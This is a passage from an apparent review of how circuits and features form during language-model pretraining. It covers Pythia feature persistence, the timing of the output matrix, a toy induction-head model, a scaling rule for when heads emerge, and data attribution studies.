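The early model relies more on features for particular words and word endings, and the later model relies more on features for grammatical classes. Accuracy is about the same at 4 billion tokens and at the end of training, and these two checkpoints share many important features, but many others matter at only one of them. This fits the evidence that the heads in Pythia-1B's agreement circuit changed after accuracy had levelled off. The crosscoders can't show when these later changes happened, because they include no checkpoint between 4 billion tokens and the end of training.

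The shares also leave out the sign and size of an effect. A feature with an effect of 0.3 early and −0.3 late gets a share of one half each time, even though it has gone from helping to hurting. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient estimates don't guarantee that a feature has a causal role and that labelling features by hand is partly subjective.

They also report that features merge, but the evidence comes from BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM had features that responded to only one language, such as a detector for English main verbs. By 341 billion tokens, the languages shared more of their ten most important features, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

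This increase is better evidence of merging than the individual examples. For example, one feature responds to relative pronouns in five languages, but its shares are almost equal at all three checkpoints. A crosscoder computes a single activation for all three checkpoints, so it can't show whether the feature was already multilingual at 6 billion tokens.

### About fifty features that last

To find features that persist through training, Stecher and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They called a feature a "persistent carrier" if they could match it across at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 such features in Pythia-160M, 73% of which were present by step 1000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 59% of which were present by then.

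The definition favours early dates, because a feature has to appear by step 40,000 to be in four of the six checkpoints, which leaves only three possible dates. In Pythia-160M, the number of lasting features present by step 1000 is 37 whether the definition requires four, five or six checkpoints. Their share of all lasting features rises to 86% with five checkpoints and necessarily to 100% with six, because a feature in all six is also in the first. Stecher and colleagues argue that this rise strengthens the case for early formation, but it occurs only because the stricter definitions exclude features that formed later.

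There is also no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1000, so these features could have formed at any time in the first 2.1 billion tokens. About a third of them were already weakly active in the untrained model. Stecher and colleagues report that new features appear about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The later checkpoints are further apart, which exaggerates this difference because features that form and disappear between two checkpoints aren't counted.

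To test whether the lasting features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once and measured the increase in the model's loss. They compared this with two control groups of about the same size:

- Non-lasting roots also rank high in the hierarchy of features, which means that the text where they are active includes the text where many other features are active. They were matched across fewer than four checkpoints.
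- Leaves are at the bottom of the hierarchy and include no other feature's text in this way. Leaves are usually narrow, but Stecher and colleagues chose ones that resembled the lasting features in layer and frequency of activity.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M, added loss in nats | Pythia-410M, added loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-lasting roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
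| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the 95% intervals for the lasting features and the non-lasting roots overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. The lasting features may well matter more, but these figures don't establish it. Comparing the two losses on each of the 32 test passages would be a better test, because it would remove the variation between passages.

In Pythia-410M, removing the lasting features clearly harms performance the most. However, removing leaves does more harm than removing non-lasting roots, the reverse of the order in Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues had intended the leaves as a baseline whose removal would have almost no effect. This result means that a high place in the hierarchy doesn't by itself make a feature important, and it weakens the claim that the two models show the same pattern.

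In Pythia-160M, the added loss also comes mostly from removing features that are hard to interpret. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 lasting features by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 low-confidence features, which respond to things like broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text and HTML separators, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which include features for word endings and sentence openings, raised it by 0.001 nats. Almost none of the added loss remains without the low-confidence group, though Stecher and colleagues maintain that their result holds even without it.

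The autoencoder failed altogether on one layer of Pythia-160M, the last (layer 11). The number of active features dropped from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder for ten times as long still gave only 38 active features.

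Stecher and colleagues trace the failure to a change in the layer itself, whose activity had shrunk to about 13 effective dimensions. Finding no lasting features there doesn't show that the layer has none. If the baseline for the removal tests also used this poor reconstruction, the model was already damaged before the tests began, which could help explain the wide intervals for Pythia-160M.

The dictionaries were also trained on little data. Each one for Pythia-160M has about 49,000 features and was trained on at most 256,000 token positions, compared with 400 million for the crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other random starts, the number of lasting features varied by no more than 12%, and in Pythia-410M the gap between lasting features and non-lasting roots appeared every time.

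They also tried to predict at step 1000 which features would last. A simple classifier ranked a feature that would last above one that would not about four times out of five. That is much better than chance, but lasting features are so rare that only 4 of the classifier's top 37 picks lasted.

### The output matrix has its own timeline

All the methods that judge a model by its answers depend on the output matrix, also called the unembedding, which converts the final vector into logits. This matrix is itself still changing early in training. If $h$ is the final vector and $w$ is the row of the matrix for some token, the token's logit is $h \cdot w$, and between two checkpoints it changes by

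$$\Delta(h \cdot w) = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

A rise in the logit of "are" can therefore come from a better final vector, a better output matrix or both.

He and colleagues tracked the matrix with a crosscoder trained on weights instead of activations. Its inputs are the matrix rows for every token in the vocabulary at 32 checkpoints, so it needs no text. They combined six measures of change, such as how far the feature directions turn, and looked for the period when all six are high. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this period runs from step 512 to about step 1600. Pythia has no published checkpoint at step 1600, so that endpoint is presumably interpolated between steps 1000 and 2000.

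The matrix also becomes organized by meaning at about this time. He and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify 35 broad categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the matrix rows of Pythia-160M. The classifier's median accuracy rose from 49.9% at the start of training to 87.4% at the end, and all 35 categories had passed the test by step 1000.

The rest of the model can encode information before the output matrix can use it. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a classifier trained on the final vectors could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model's choice of verb was still at chance, and no output matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint did better with the same vectors. The same classifier was near chance when given only the tokens of the prompt, so some part of the model must already have been carrying information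 about the subject to the end of the prompt.

Swapping matrices between checkpoints gives more direct evidence that the output matrix lags. When He and colleagues combined Pythia-1B's final vectors from step 256 with the output matrix from step 1000, the loss on ordinary text fell by 1.50 nats. With vectors from step 512, it fell by 0.15 nats.

The evidence for a similar result on agreement is weaker. Using the matrix from the end of training raised accuracy on step 1000 vectors from 80.0% to 92.5%. But when the researchers rotated that matrix to align it with the one from step 1000, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves the relations among the rows, so the gain must have depended on the orientation of the matrix as a whole.

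He and colleagues also trained four models with 31 million parameters each to test whether the matrix's own learning rate affects its timing. The typical feature of the matrix peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 at the normal rate, and at step 32 at four times the normal rate. The fastest run also had a much lower loss early on, although the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats.

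Halving the warmup period for the overall learning rate did not move the peak. This null result is weak evidence because the change only doubles the early learning rate. If a fourfold increase halves the number of steps before the peak, a twofold increase should reduce it by a factor of about 1.4, which is too small a change to detect with checkpoints at powers of two.

These results affect estimates of when name-mover heads form, because the copy score for those heads uses the output matrix. They don't affect the estimates for induction and previous-token heads, which rely on attention scores. A name-mover head might already carry the right name at step 512 but score low because the matrix can't yet turn the head's output into the right logit. He and colleagues list the work of Tigges and colleagues among the studies with this ambiguity.

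The dip in name prediction at step 2000 is harder to attribute to the output matrix, because transplanting one fully trained attention head reversed Pythia-160M's preference while the early output matrix was still in place.

### The rise and fall of effective rank

Some measurements describe the whole residual stream rather than particular features. Effective rank is an estimate of how many directions the vectors vary along. Song and colleagues use a version that they calculate from the covariance matrix $C$ of the vectors in a document:

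$$d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}$$

If the variation is spread equally over $k$ directions, $d_C$ equals $k$.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports three phases in the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The models' representation vectors first collapse onto a few directions while the learning rate warms up, then expand into more directions, and later compress again. These changes are not visible in the loss, which falls almost steadily throughout.

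The timing of the last phase varies by model and by layer. According to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Pythia-1.4B compresses late in training, but Pythia-6.9B is still expanding, probably because it has had too little training for its size. In Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues found that the effective rank of layer 4 rises from 471 at step 10,000 to 504 at step 40,000, then falls to 367 by the end of training. In layer 11, it falls from 160 to 6 over the same period.

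A layer with a low effective rank can still have many features. If the vectors vary along 100 directions, one with a variance of 100 and the rest with a variance of 1, the formula gives an effective rank of only 3.9, although the other 99 directions may all carry information. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the effective rank ends at 6, but the autoencoder still works and finds lasting features. The fall in rank may therefore reflect variance growing very large along a few directions rather than a loss of features.

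### Whether features and heads date the same change

Several Pythia models change a great deal between about steps 512 and 2000. In this period, most of the features studied by Ge and colleagues begin to form, the output matrix reorganizes, induction heads appear and subject-verb agreement improves. Feature studies therefore support the view that the change is broad and not limited to a few attention heads.

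These results don't show that all the changes were a single event. Only three checkpoints were published from step 512 to step 2000, so changes more than a billion tokens apart can first appear at the same checkpoint. The learning rate also stops rising at step 1430, which could affect many parts of the model at once without any of them depending on the others. In Pythia-6.9B, subject number is already present in the final vectors by step 512, so at least one part of the change had begun earlier.

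The timing of features and heads also differs later in training. Most induction features in Pythia-6.9B appear long after the induction heads, and in Pythia-1B, features that matter for grammatical agreement continue to emerge after 4 billion tokens. Early heads may supply a general mechanism that later features make more specific. Testing this would require removing the early induction heads at, say, step 50,000 and checking whether the induction features disappear.

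### Why a feature is not yet a circuit

A feature shows that some information is present in a layer, but a circuit also includes the components that write the information and those that use it. In Pythia-1B's subject-verb agreement, for example, the most important heads for carrying information about the subject change during training. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoder on the middle of the model, below both the heads that matter most early in training and those that matter most later. It could therefore find the same features for plural nouns before and after the change, and those features would not reveal that the heads had changed.

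Ge and colleagues' crosscoders likewise cover one layer per model. Stecher and colleagues connect features in different layers, and by the end of training 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M are linked to the lasting ones. But they link two features when they are active on overlapping text, which doesn't show that one affects the other. For example, a feature for sentence openings and a feature for the word "However" will overlap either way.

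He et al. come closer to tracing a connection. They combined Pythia-1B's vectors from step 1000 with a reconstruction of the final output matrix, and this combination chose the right verb 90.0% of the time. Removing eight features of the matrix reduced this to 48.7%, and keeping only those eight gave 93.8%. These features identify the last step of the computation, in which the final vector determines the verb, but not the heads and neurons that supply the information.

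To turn features into a circuit, researchers would have to change a feature in one layer, measure the effect on features in later layers, and then test the connected set for faithfulness. They would have to repeat this at each checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues leave extending the work from single features to circuits for future research.

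## Models trained to find out what sets the date

The released Pythia models show that induction heads form around step 1000, but not why. All of them were trained with the same batch size, the same sequence length and nearly the same text, so any of these could have determined when the heads form. Researchers have therefore trained new models, changing one thing at a time. Most of this work concerns induction heads, and the models range from one simple enough to analyze with a proof to a language model trained on 100 billion tokens.

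### An induction head made of three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. The model receives a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors, so the model can't memorize which label belongs to which item and has to look it up in the list.

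For vectors of length $D$, the simplified version of this model has $28D^2$ weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers can describe all these weights throughout training if the weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible lists. The proof relies on symmetry. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves the task unchanged, and the average gradient has no preferred direction either. Each block of a weight matrix therefore has a fixed pattern that can only grow or shrink.

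Only three of the 19 numbers become large, and together they form an induction head:

| Number | What it controls | Time to emerge with $N$ pairs in the list |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | Outputting the label that the second head attends to | Proportional to $N$ |
| $\beta$ | Attending from the repeated item to the label that follows its first occurrence | Proportional to $N^2$ |
| $\alpha$ | Attending from each label to the item just before it | Proportional to $N^2$ |

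When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the loss followed almost the same curve and the head formed slightly sooner. They also prove that the numbers always emerge in the order shown.

Copying ($\gamma$) comes first because it helps even while both attention heads are untrained. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so the second head returns an average of everything in the list. That average includes the right label, so outputting it gives a lower loss than outputting nothing.

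Matching ($\beta$) comes next. Evenly spread attention in the first layer gives every position a faint trace of the items before it. Among the labels, an item's own label has the strongest trace of that item, so the second head can use the trace to find the right label. The trace gets fainter as the list gets longer, so $\beta$ grows slowly in long lists. Once $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are in place, any improvement in the first head's attention directly lowers the loss, so $\alpha$ rises quickly.

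An induction head can therefore form abruptly without any sudden change in the data. The weights change throughout the long wait before it forms, but the answers hardly improve because the matching step receives little usable input until $\alpha$ rises.

In the toy model, the weights for matching start to change first and previous-token attention develops last. This order seems to conflict with the usual account of induction, in which matching is useless until a previous-token head has labelled the positions. However, the second head's attention stays spread out until $\alpha$ grows, so until then the head would fail the prefix-matching test used on Pythia. The toy model therefore doesn't predict that an induction head will pass this test before a previous-token head exists. Previous-token attention is also useful for more than induction in a language model, since the last two tokens predict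 the next one better than the last token alone, whereas in the toy task induction is its only use.

The proof of the order and timing needs stronger assumptions than the proof about the 19 numbers. Under these assumptions, only the three numbers can change, all the vectors are at right angles to one another, and the question is always about the last pair in the list. Muşat and colleagues count a number as having emerged when it passes 1/2, which is early. With $\beta$ at 1/2 and perfect previous-token attention, the right label gets only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as much attention as any other position.

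Another way to study abrupt formation is to hold one part of the mechanism fixed while the rest trains. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* takes this approach, intervening on the forward pass of models that learn a synthetic task. The toy model suggests that if the first head attended perfectly to the previous token from the start, the trace that $\beta$ depends on would no longer fade in long lists, and the wait should grow in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$. Olsson and colleagues intervened in a similar way by giving their models blended keys, which made a previous-token head unnecessary, and in-context learning appeared sooner.

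### A rule for the date

To find out what determines when induction heads form, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained GPT-2-style models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*). They varied the batch size (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). To date the heads' formation, they fitted three straight lines to the model's highest prefix-matching score over training and took the point where the flat first line meets the steep second one.

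For six combinations of settings, they trained with three random seeds. These are the average dates, converted from the logarithms in the paper:

| Batch size | Context size | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

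Raising the batch size can make induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. At a context size of 1,024, raising it from 16 to 512 meant the heads began to form in a quarter as many steps, but each step used 32 times as much text, so the model had trained on eight times as many tokens by then.

Aoyama and colleagues summarize their results in a rule for the number of steps $U$ at batch size $B$ and context size $C$:

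$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying the number of steps by $BC$ gives the number of tokens, which is proportional to $B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. Doubling the batch size should therefore cut the number of steps by about 23% and raise the number of tokens by about 55%.

For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the rule gives about 400 steps, or 0.85 billion tokens. This is the point where the score starts to rise, so it fits reasonably well with Pythia-1B having no strong induction head at step 512 but having one at step 1000.

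The rule has no term for model size. When Aoyama and colleagues added one, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125. The largest model in the fit, Pythia-6.9B, has about 140 times as many parameters as the smallest. Over that range, an exponent at either end of the interval would change the date by a factor of nearly two, so the fit rules out a much larger effect of model size but not a nearly twofold one.

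The published correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986, which makes the rule look more exact than it is. Both counts include the factor $BC$, which varies greatly between models, so they would be correlated even if the rule predicted the number of steps badly. A stricter test is to fit the rule to four fifths of the models and predict the steps for the rest. The rule still did well in five such tests, explaining 77% to 93% of the variance.

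The rule may also fail at large batch sizes. It predicts that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 1.67, but in the three-seed averages the factor is only 1.19. Pythia's batch size is larger than 512.

The rule also doesn't account for the learning rate. All the new models had the same peak rate and finished warmup after 1% of training, which is about 19 steps at a batch size of 512. In Pythia, warmup lasts until step 1430, so induction heads form while the learning rate is still rising. A shorter warmup might move the date, but these experiments can't show by how much.

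The effect of context size seems to conflict with the toy model, where a longer list delays the head. Aoyama and colleagues point out that with a longer context, each training step covers more text and more repeated phrases, which should help the head form, but the model also has to find the earlier occurrence among more tokens, which should hinder it. In their experiments, the first two effects mostly outweighed the third. They also saw signs that heads may form later again at the largest context sizes, but they don't know whether this pattern is general or whether harder retrieval causes it.

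### How much repetition a model needs

An induction head is useful only if word pairs recur. Aoyama and colleagues measure this in two ways. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats (the second and third "the" and the second "cat"), so the frequency is 1/3. Of these three, only the third "the" is followed by a word that followed it before ("cat"), so the reliability is also 1/3.

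The experiment used 60 models trained on artificial text, which was built from the word-pair statistics of real web text and varied in frequency and reliability. Both measures mattered, but reliability mattered more than twice as much. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped. Both kinds of text contain the same number of repeated pairs, but in the second kind, copying the word that came next the first time is usually a mistake.

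The boundary between success and failure follows the formula

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

This boundary doesn't carry over to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on such stretches did form induction heads. This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven, whereas the artificial text had the same rate of repetition everywhere. A model can learn to copy from a few highly repetitive passages even if it couldn't learn to from the average passage.

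In a further experiment with fully synthetic text, repetition led heads to pass the attention test only if each word also affected the probability of the next one. When repetition was near the boundary, heads formed only in text where words belonged to categories and a few words were very common while most were rare, as in natural language.

These experiments do not test whether repetition changes the date, because Aoyama and colleagues recorded only whether a head had formed by the end of training. They tested the date separately, using natural 64-token passages and varying the share that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the induction score rose more steeply and ended higher, but the heads did not form significantly earlier. This is only weak evidence against an effect on the date, because the correlation between repetition and date was large (−0.64) and the reported significance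 level implies that it came from only about seven models.

### Earlier is not always better

Aoyama and colleagues also compared the date when heads formed with the loss at the end of training. As the batch size rose from 4 to 64, heads formed in fewer steps and the final loss fell. Above 64, the final loss rose, although heads formed no later.

The later rise probably has little to do with induction heads. Every model trained on a billion tokens, so a model with a batch size of 4 took about 244,000 steps and one with a batch size of 512 took about 1,900. Too few steps can leave a model undertrained even if its heads form early. Batch size affects both when induction heads form and the final loss, so the relation between the two can't show whether forming heads earlier helps or harms a model.

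### Which training text builds the head

Induction heads could depend on a few special passages or on the text as a whole. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, addressed this by estimating how much each training sequence strengthens a particular head. Their measure for a sequence $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta} L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta} f$$

where $\theta$ contains only the weights of that head, $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the sequence, and $f$ measures how well the head does its job. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Multiplying the gradient by its inverse estimates how the weights would shift if $z$ counted for slightly more in training. The formula then gives the effect of this shift on $f$. For an induction head, $f$ is the amount the head directly adds to the logit of the right token on repeated random sequences.

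Chen, Luo and Pan retrained Pythia models with 14 million, 31 million, 70 million and 160 million parameters, saving checkpoints far more often than in the public releases. They scored every training sequence from around the time the strongest induction head formed, about a million per model, and selected roughly the top tenth. Then they trained the models again, either with extra copies of these sequences or without learning from them.

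Extra copies of the selected sequences made the head form sooner, while leaving those sequences out delayed or weakened it. Adding or removing random sequences had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. In both cases, models trained with and without the selected sequences eventually reached similar scores, so these sequences affect when the head forms more than whether it does.

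The most influential sequences are highly repetitive. They include XML, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless strings, such as the same four letters repeated. The top 10% of sequences account for up to half of the total positive influence. This fits the idea that uneven repetition lets models form induction heads even when the text has little repetition on average.

Simple repetition doesn't fully explain the influential sequences' effect, though. Chen, Luo and Pan also inserted text with the same repeated pairs and triplets of tokens, matched for source and predictability, and it had a smaller effect than the influential sequences. Artificial text based on patterns in the influential sequences raised the induction score by about 0.05 in each of the four models by the end of the training interval, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in Pythia-14M.

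The same changes to the data also affected in-context learning, measured much as Olsson and colleagues measured it. The models used earlier text better when the induction head formed sooner and worse when it formed later. This is stronger evidence that the head improves in-context learning than seeing both appear at the same time in an ordinary training run. But it doesn't isolate the head's effect, because repetitive text could also teach other parts of the model to use the context, and Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

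### What the finer checkpoints show

The frequent checkpoints also help with the gap between steps 512 and 1000 in the public releases. Chen, Luo and Pan ended each induction window at about the point where the head's score reached a stable level of 0.4 to 0.5, and chose the windows for previous-token heads in a similar way:

| Model | Steps studied for the induction head | Steps studied for the previous-token head |
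|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1000–1999 | 0–1199 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1199 | 0–1099 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 0–899 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 0–699 |

In all four models, the window for the previous-token head ends before the window for the induction head, as the usual account of induction predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is about 100 steps in three of the models and the two kinds of head have different tests.

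The dates also depend on size among these small models. The induction window ends near step 2000 in Pythia-14M but near step 800 in Pythia-160M. The windows are only a rough guide to the dates, because the scores without added text range from 0.30 in Pythia-70M to 0.51 in Pythia-160M. Even so, Pythia-160M seems to have been at least as far along at step 800 as Pythia-14M was at step 2000. The rule from Aoyama and colleagues predicts the same date for both, but they fitted it only to models with at least 50 million parameters. Size may stop mattering much somewhere above 50 million parameters.

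### Steady supply, sudden change

The head forms within a short period, but the influential sequences are spread about evenly through training. Chen, Luo and Pan divided training into intervals of 100 steps and found about the same number, with about the same scores, in each one. They then replaced the influential sequences from steps 1400 to 1500 of Pythia-14M's training with ones from earlier or later intervals. These worked too, and all did better than random replacements.

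One would expect an even spread from well-mixed text, though Chen, Luo and Pan found it surprising. Their procedure scores every sequence with a single set of weights, so the scores can't reflect changes in the model during training. The result rules out the possibility that Pythia happened to reach a batch of unusually useful text when the head formed. That leaves an explanation like the one in the toy model, where steady training leads to sudden improvement.

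Another run randomly excluded 95% of the sequences in the window from training, and the induction score still rose. The number of steps stayed the same, and each step still used about 51 of its 1,024 sequences. By the rule from Aoyama and colleagues, cutting the batch size to a twentieth should only triple the number of steps needed, because $20^{0.37}$ is about 3. The rule therefore predicts that growth would slow but continue, so the rising score doesn't show that the head barely needs the data. The window also fell in the middle of the head's formation, so the experiment shows that the head can continue to form with much less text, but not that it could have started to form with so little.

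The even spread doesn't mean that a sequence is equally useful whenever the model sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that the influence of one example on another changes during training and can even reverse. They measure influence by how the losses on the two examples vary together across many slightly different versions of the model. If some versions are still in an old stage of learning and the rest have moved to a new one, the difference between the stages adds

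$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_i^{\text{old}}-\mu_i^{\text{new}})(\mu_j^{\text{old}}-\mu_j^{\text{new}})$$

to this shared variation. Here $\pi$ is the share of versions in the old stage, and $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the average losses on the two examples. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the versions are evenly split and 0.09 when 90% are in one stage. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially for examples that the two stages handle very differently.

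The test used a small linear network that learned facts about animals and plants. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from mammals, and then individual species. Training on a dog improved the network's predictions about a sparrow while it was learning what animals have in common, but made them worse later, when it was learning how birds differ from mammals. Removing an example for a short period did the most damage when the example's measured influence was highest.

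Lee and colleagues report sudden changes in influence in language models as well, including for the repeated patterns that induction heads use. The swaps in Pythia-14M don't conflict with this. Chen, Luo and Pan moved all the sequences into the same 100 steps, so they tested whether it matters where a sequence comes from, not when the model sees it.

### Whether an early start lasts

If repetitive text makes the induction circuit form earlier, using it early in training might produce a better final model. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Should Data Teach?* with two language models of 1.5 billion parameters, which started from the same weights and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One model trained first on 1.2 billion tokens of sequences chosen to build the induction circuit, while the other had those sequences spread through training in the ordinary order.

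The researchers chose the sequences by applying the influence measure from Chen, Luo and Pan to a smaller model. The first part of the chosen text trained previous-token attention and matching together, and the second part concentrated on matching. Previous-token attention formed early in both models, but matching formed sooner in the model that started training on the chosen text.

That model kept a lower loss on held-out text until the end of training. It reached the other model's final performance after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Loss usually falls slowly late in training, so even a small difference in loss can correspond to a saving of billions of tokens.

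The long comparison also has only one run of each kind, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. The special start also did better in three pairs of shorter runs, each with 3 billion tokens. These pairs make an early benefit more convincing, but they can't show that it lasts. The long comparison also doesn't establish that the circuit caused the benefit, because starting with structured, repetitive text could help other parts of the model too. A third 100-billion-token run with a different kind of structured text at the start would help separate these explanations.

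A smaller study by Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested different orders of the selected text on Pythia-style models with 160 million parameters. Training first on text selected for both steps together and then on text selected for matching worked better overall than mixing the two kinds throughout or reversing the order. The gains were in mathematics and code, with none on web text.

After 1.2 billion tokens, training on sequences that scored highly at a checkpoint where the circuit was still forming gave a 2.6% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) than training on those that scored highly at a later checkpoint. This also supports the view that influence changes over time, though again there was only one run of each kind.

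The Pythia experiments give less reason to expect a lasting benefit. When Chen, Luo and Pan added artificial repetitive text to the training data of three of their models, loss on Wikipedia text and factual recall were about the same as without it. They were checking for harm and found none, but they found no general improvement either. These models were at most a ninth the size of those in the 100-billion-token comparison and received far less special text, so both results can be right.

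### Do models learn the most useful skills first?

Tigges and colleagues connect the similar dates across Pythia sizes with the quantization model. In this view, a language model learns separate skills, such as repeating a phrase or closing a bracket. Each skill improves predictions for some share of the tokens, and the language model learns the most widely useful skills first.

In the simplest version, a skill takes a fixed number of useful examples $K$ to learn and is useful for a share $p$ of tokens. The model then learns it after

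$$N = \frac{K}{p}$$

tokens. For example, if induction took 20 million useful examples and helped with one token in a hundred, it would appear after 2 billion tokens. Model size isn't in the formula. A larger model has room for more of the rare skills, but it has to wait just as long for the examples.

The best support in Pythia itself comes from Chen, Luo and Pan's retraining, where induction heads formed earlier with more of the useful text and later with less. Dahiya and Blondin's IOI experiments also fit, since their small models learned to choose the right name only when the training text included examples of the task. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models fit too. They trained on the same text, but matching formed sooner in the one that saw the selected examples at the start, when those examples made up a larger share of its training.

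However, the simple formula can't be right for induction heads. When Aoyama and colleagues changed only the batch size, induction was useful for the same share of tokens, but the number of tokens needed rose eightfold. Excluding 95% of the sequences at random also left $p$ unchanged but cut the number of useful examples to a twentieth, and the head kept forming. The number of steps matters as well as the number of examples, so $K$ must depend on how the model trains. This matters less when comparing Pythia models of different sizes, which share a batch size and a context size.

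A skill's usefulness also depends on how reliable the pattern is, not just how often it occurs. Two of the artificial texts contained the same number of repeated pairs, but induction heads formed only in the one where repetition reliably predicted the next token. The explanation still holds if $p$ reflects how much a skill improves predictions overall, including the cases where it makes them worse. Measuring $p$ for a real skill is then much harder than counting examples in the Pile.

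Every list in the toy model's training requires induction, so the toy model doesn't test the effect of frequency. But frequency can't be the only influence on timing, because the wait still grows with the square of the number of pairs. The toy model also suggests another reason for similar dates across sizes, since the bound on the wait depends on the length of the list and not on the width of the model. Pythia models of all sizes are trained on sequences of the same length, so both explanations predict similar dates.

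Other results suggest that skills don't develop independently. Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained on the same text in different orders, and got a lower loss when they trained on both steps of induction before concentrating on matching. A formula based only on frequency doesn't explain why the order would matter. However, Chen, Cheng and colleagues base their result on the loss, not on when each skill formed. Lee and colleagues studied when an example is useful, and didn't vary how often a skill is needed.

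Frequency alone also doesn't explain why the two largest models learn IOI more slowly, or why Pythia-14M forms its induction head later than Pythia-160M. The later induction head might mean that the supply of examples limits when the head forms only once a model is large enough.

A direct test would vary how often one skill is useful and keep everything else fixed. Researchers could train two sizes of Pythia on the Pile with IOI-like sentences added at several rates, and save a checkpoint every 50 steps while the name-mover heads form. If frequency determines when a circuit forms, these heads should form sooner at higher rates, by about the same amount in both models, while the timing of an unrelated skill such as subject-verb agreement should hardly change. If the name-mover heads formed at the same time at every rate, the explanation would be wrong for IOI. If their timing depended on frequency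 but still differed greatly between the two sizes, frequency would matter, but it would not explain why different Pythia models learn the same task at about the same time.

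## Other seeds and other model families

The eight original Pythia models learn several tasks at about the same step regardless of size, but they share one training recipe, including the order of the text, so this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would give. Researchers can test how much of the timeline depends on chance by repeating a run with a new random seed, and how much depends on the recipe by studying models from other families.

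### Fifty runs of one recipe

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, with nine new seeds each to measure the role of chance. These 45 runs each have the usual 154 checkpoints, and the five original models bring the total to 50.

A new seed changes both the initial weights and the training sequences. The training code shuffles the documents in the Pile before joining them into sequences, so each seed puts different documents next to each other and cuts them at different points. The 160M model also has six runs that change only one of the two, three with new training sequences and three with new initial weights.

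Every run uses the same corpus, batch size, learning-rate schedule and code. If a circuit forms at the same training step with every seed, the timing didn't depend on a particular set of initial weights or a particular data order, but it could still depend on the settings the runs share.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests follows a similar path in nearly every run of a given size. On the tests these models can do at all, the answers stop being random around step 1000. They note that this matches the timing that Olsson and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues reported for induction heads and other circuits, and suggest that core functions emerge at a consistent stage regardless of size or seed. The new runs support this for behaviour, but the Pythia evidence that Van der Wal and colleagues cite for circuits comes from one run of each size.

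"Around step 1000" is also imprecise. To save compute, the models were tested at steps 512, 1000 and 3000, and then only every 10,000 steps. Two seeds that learned a task 2,000 steps apart could appear to have learned it at the same time.

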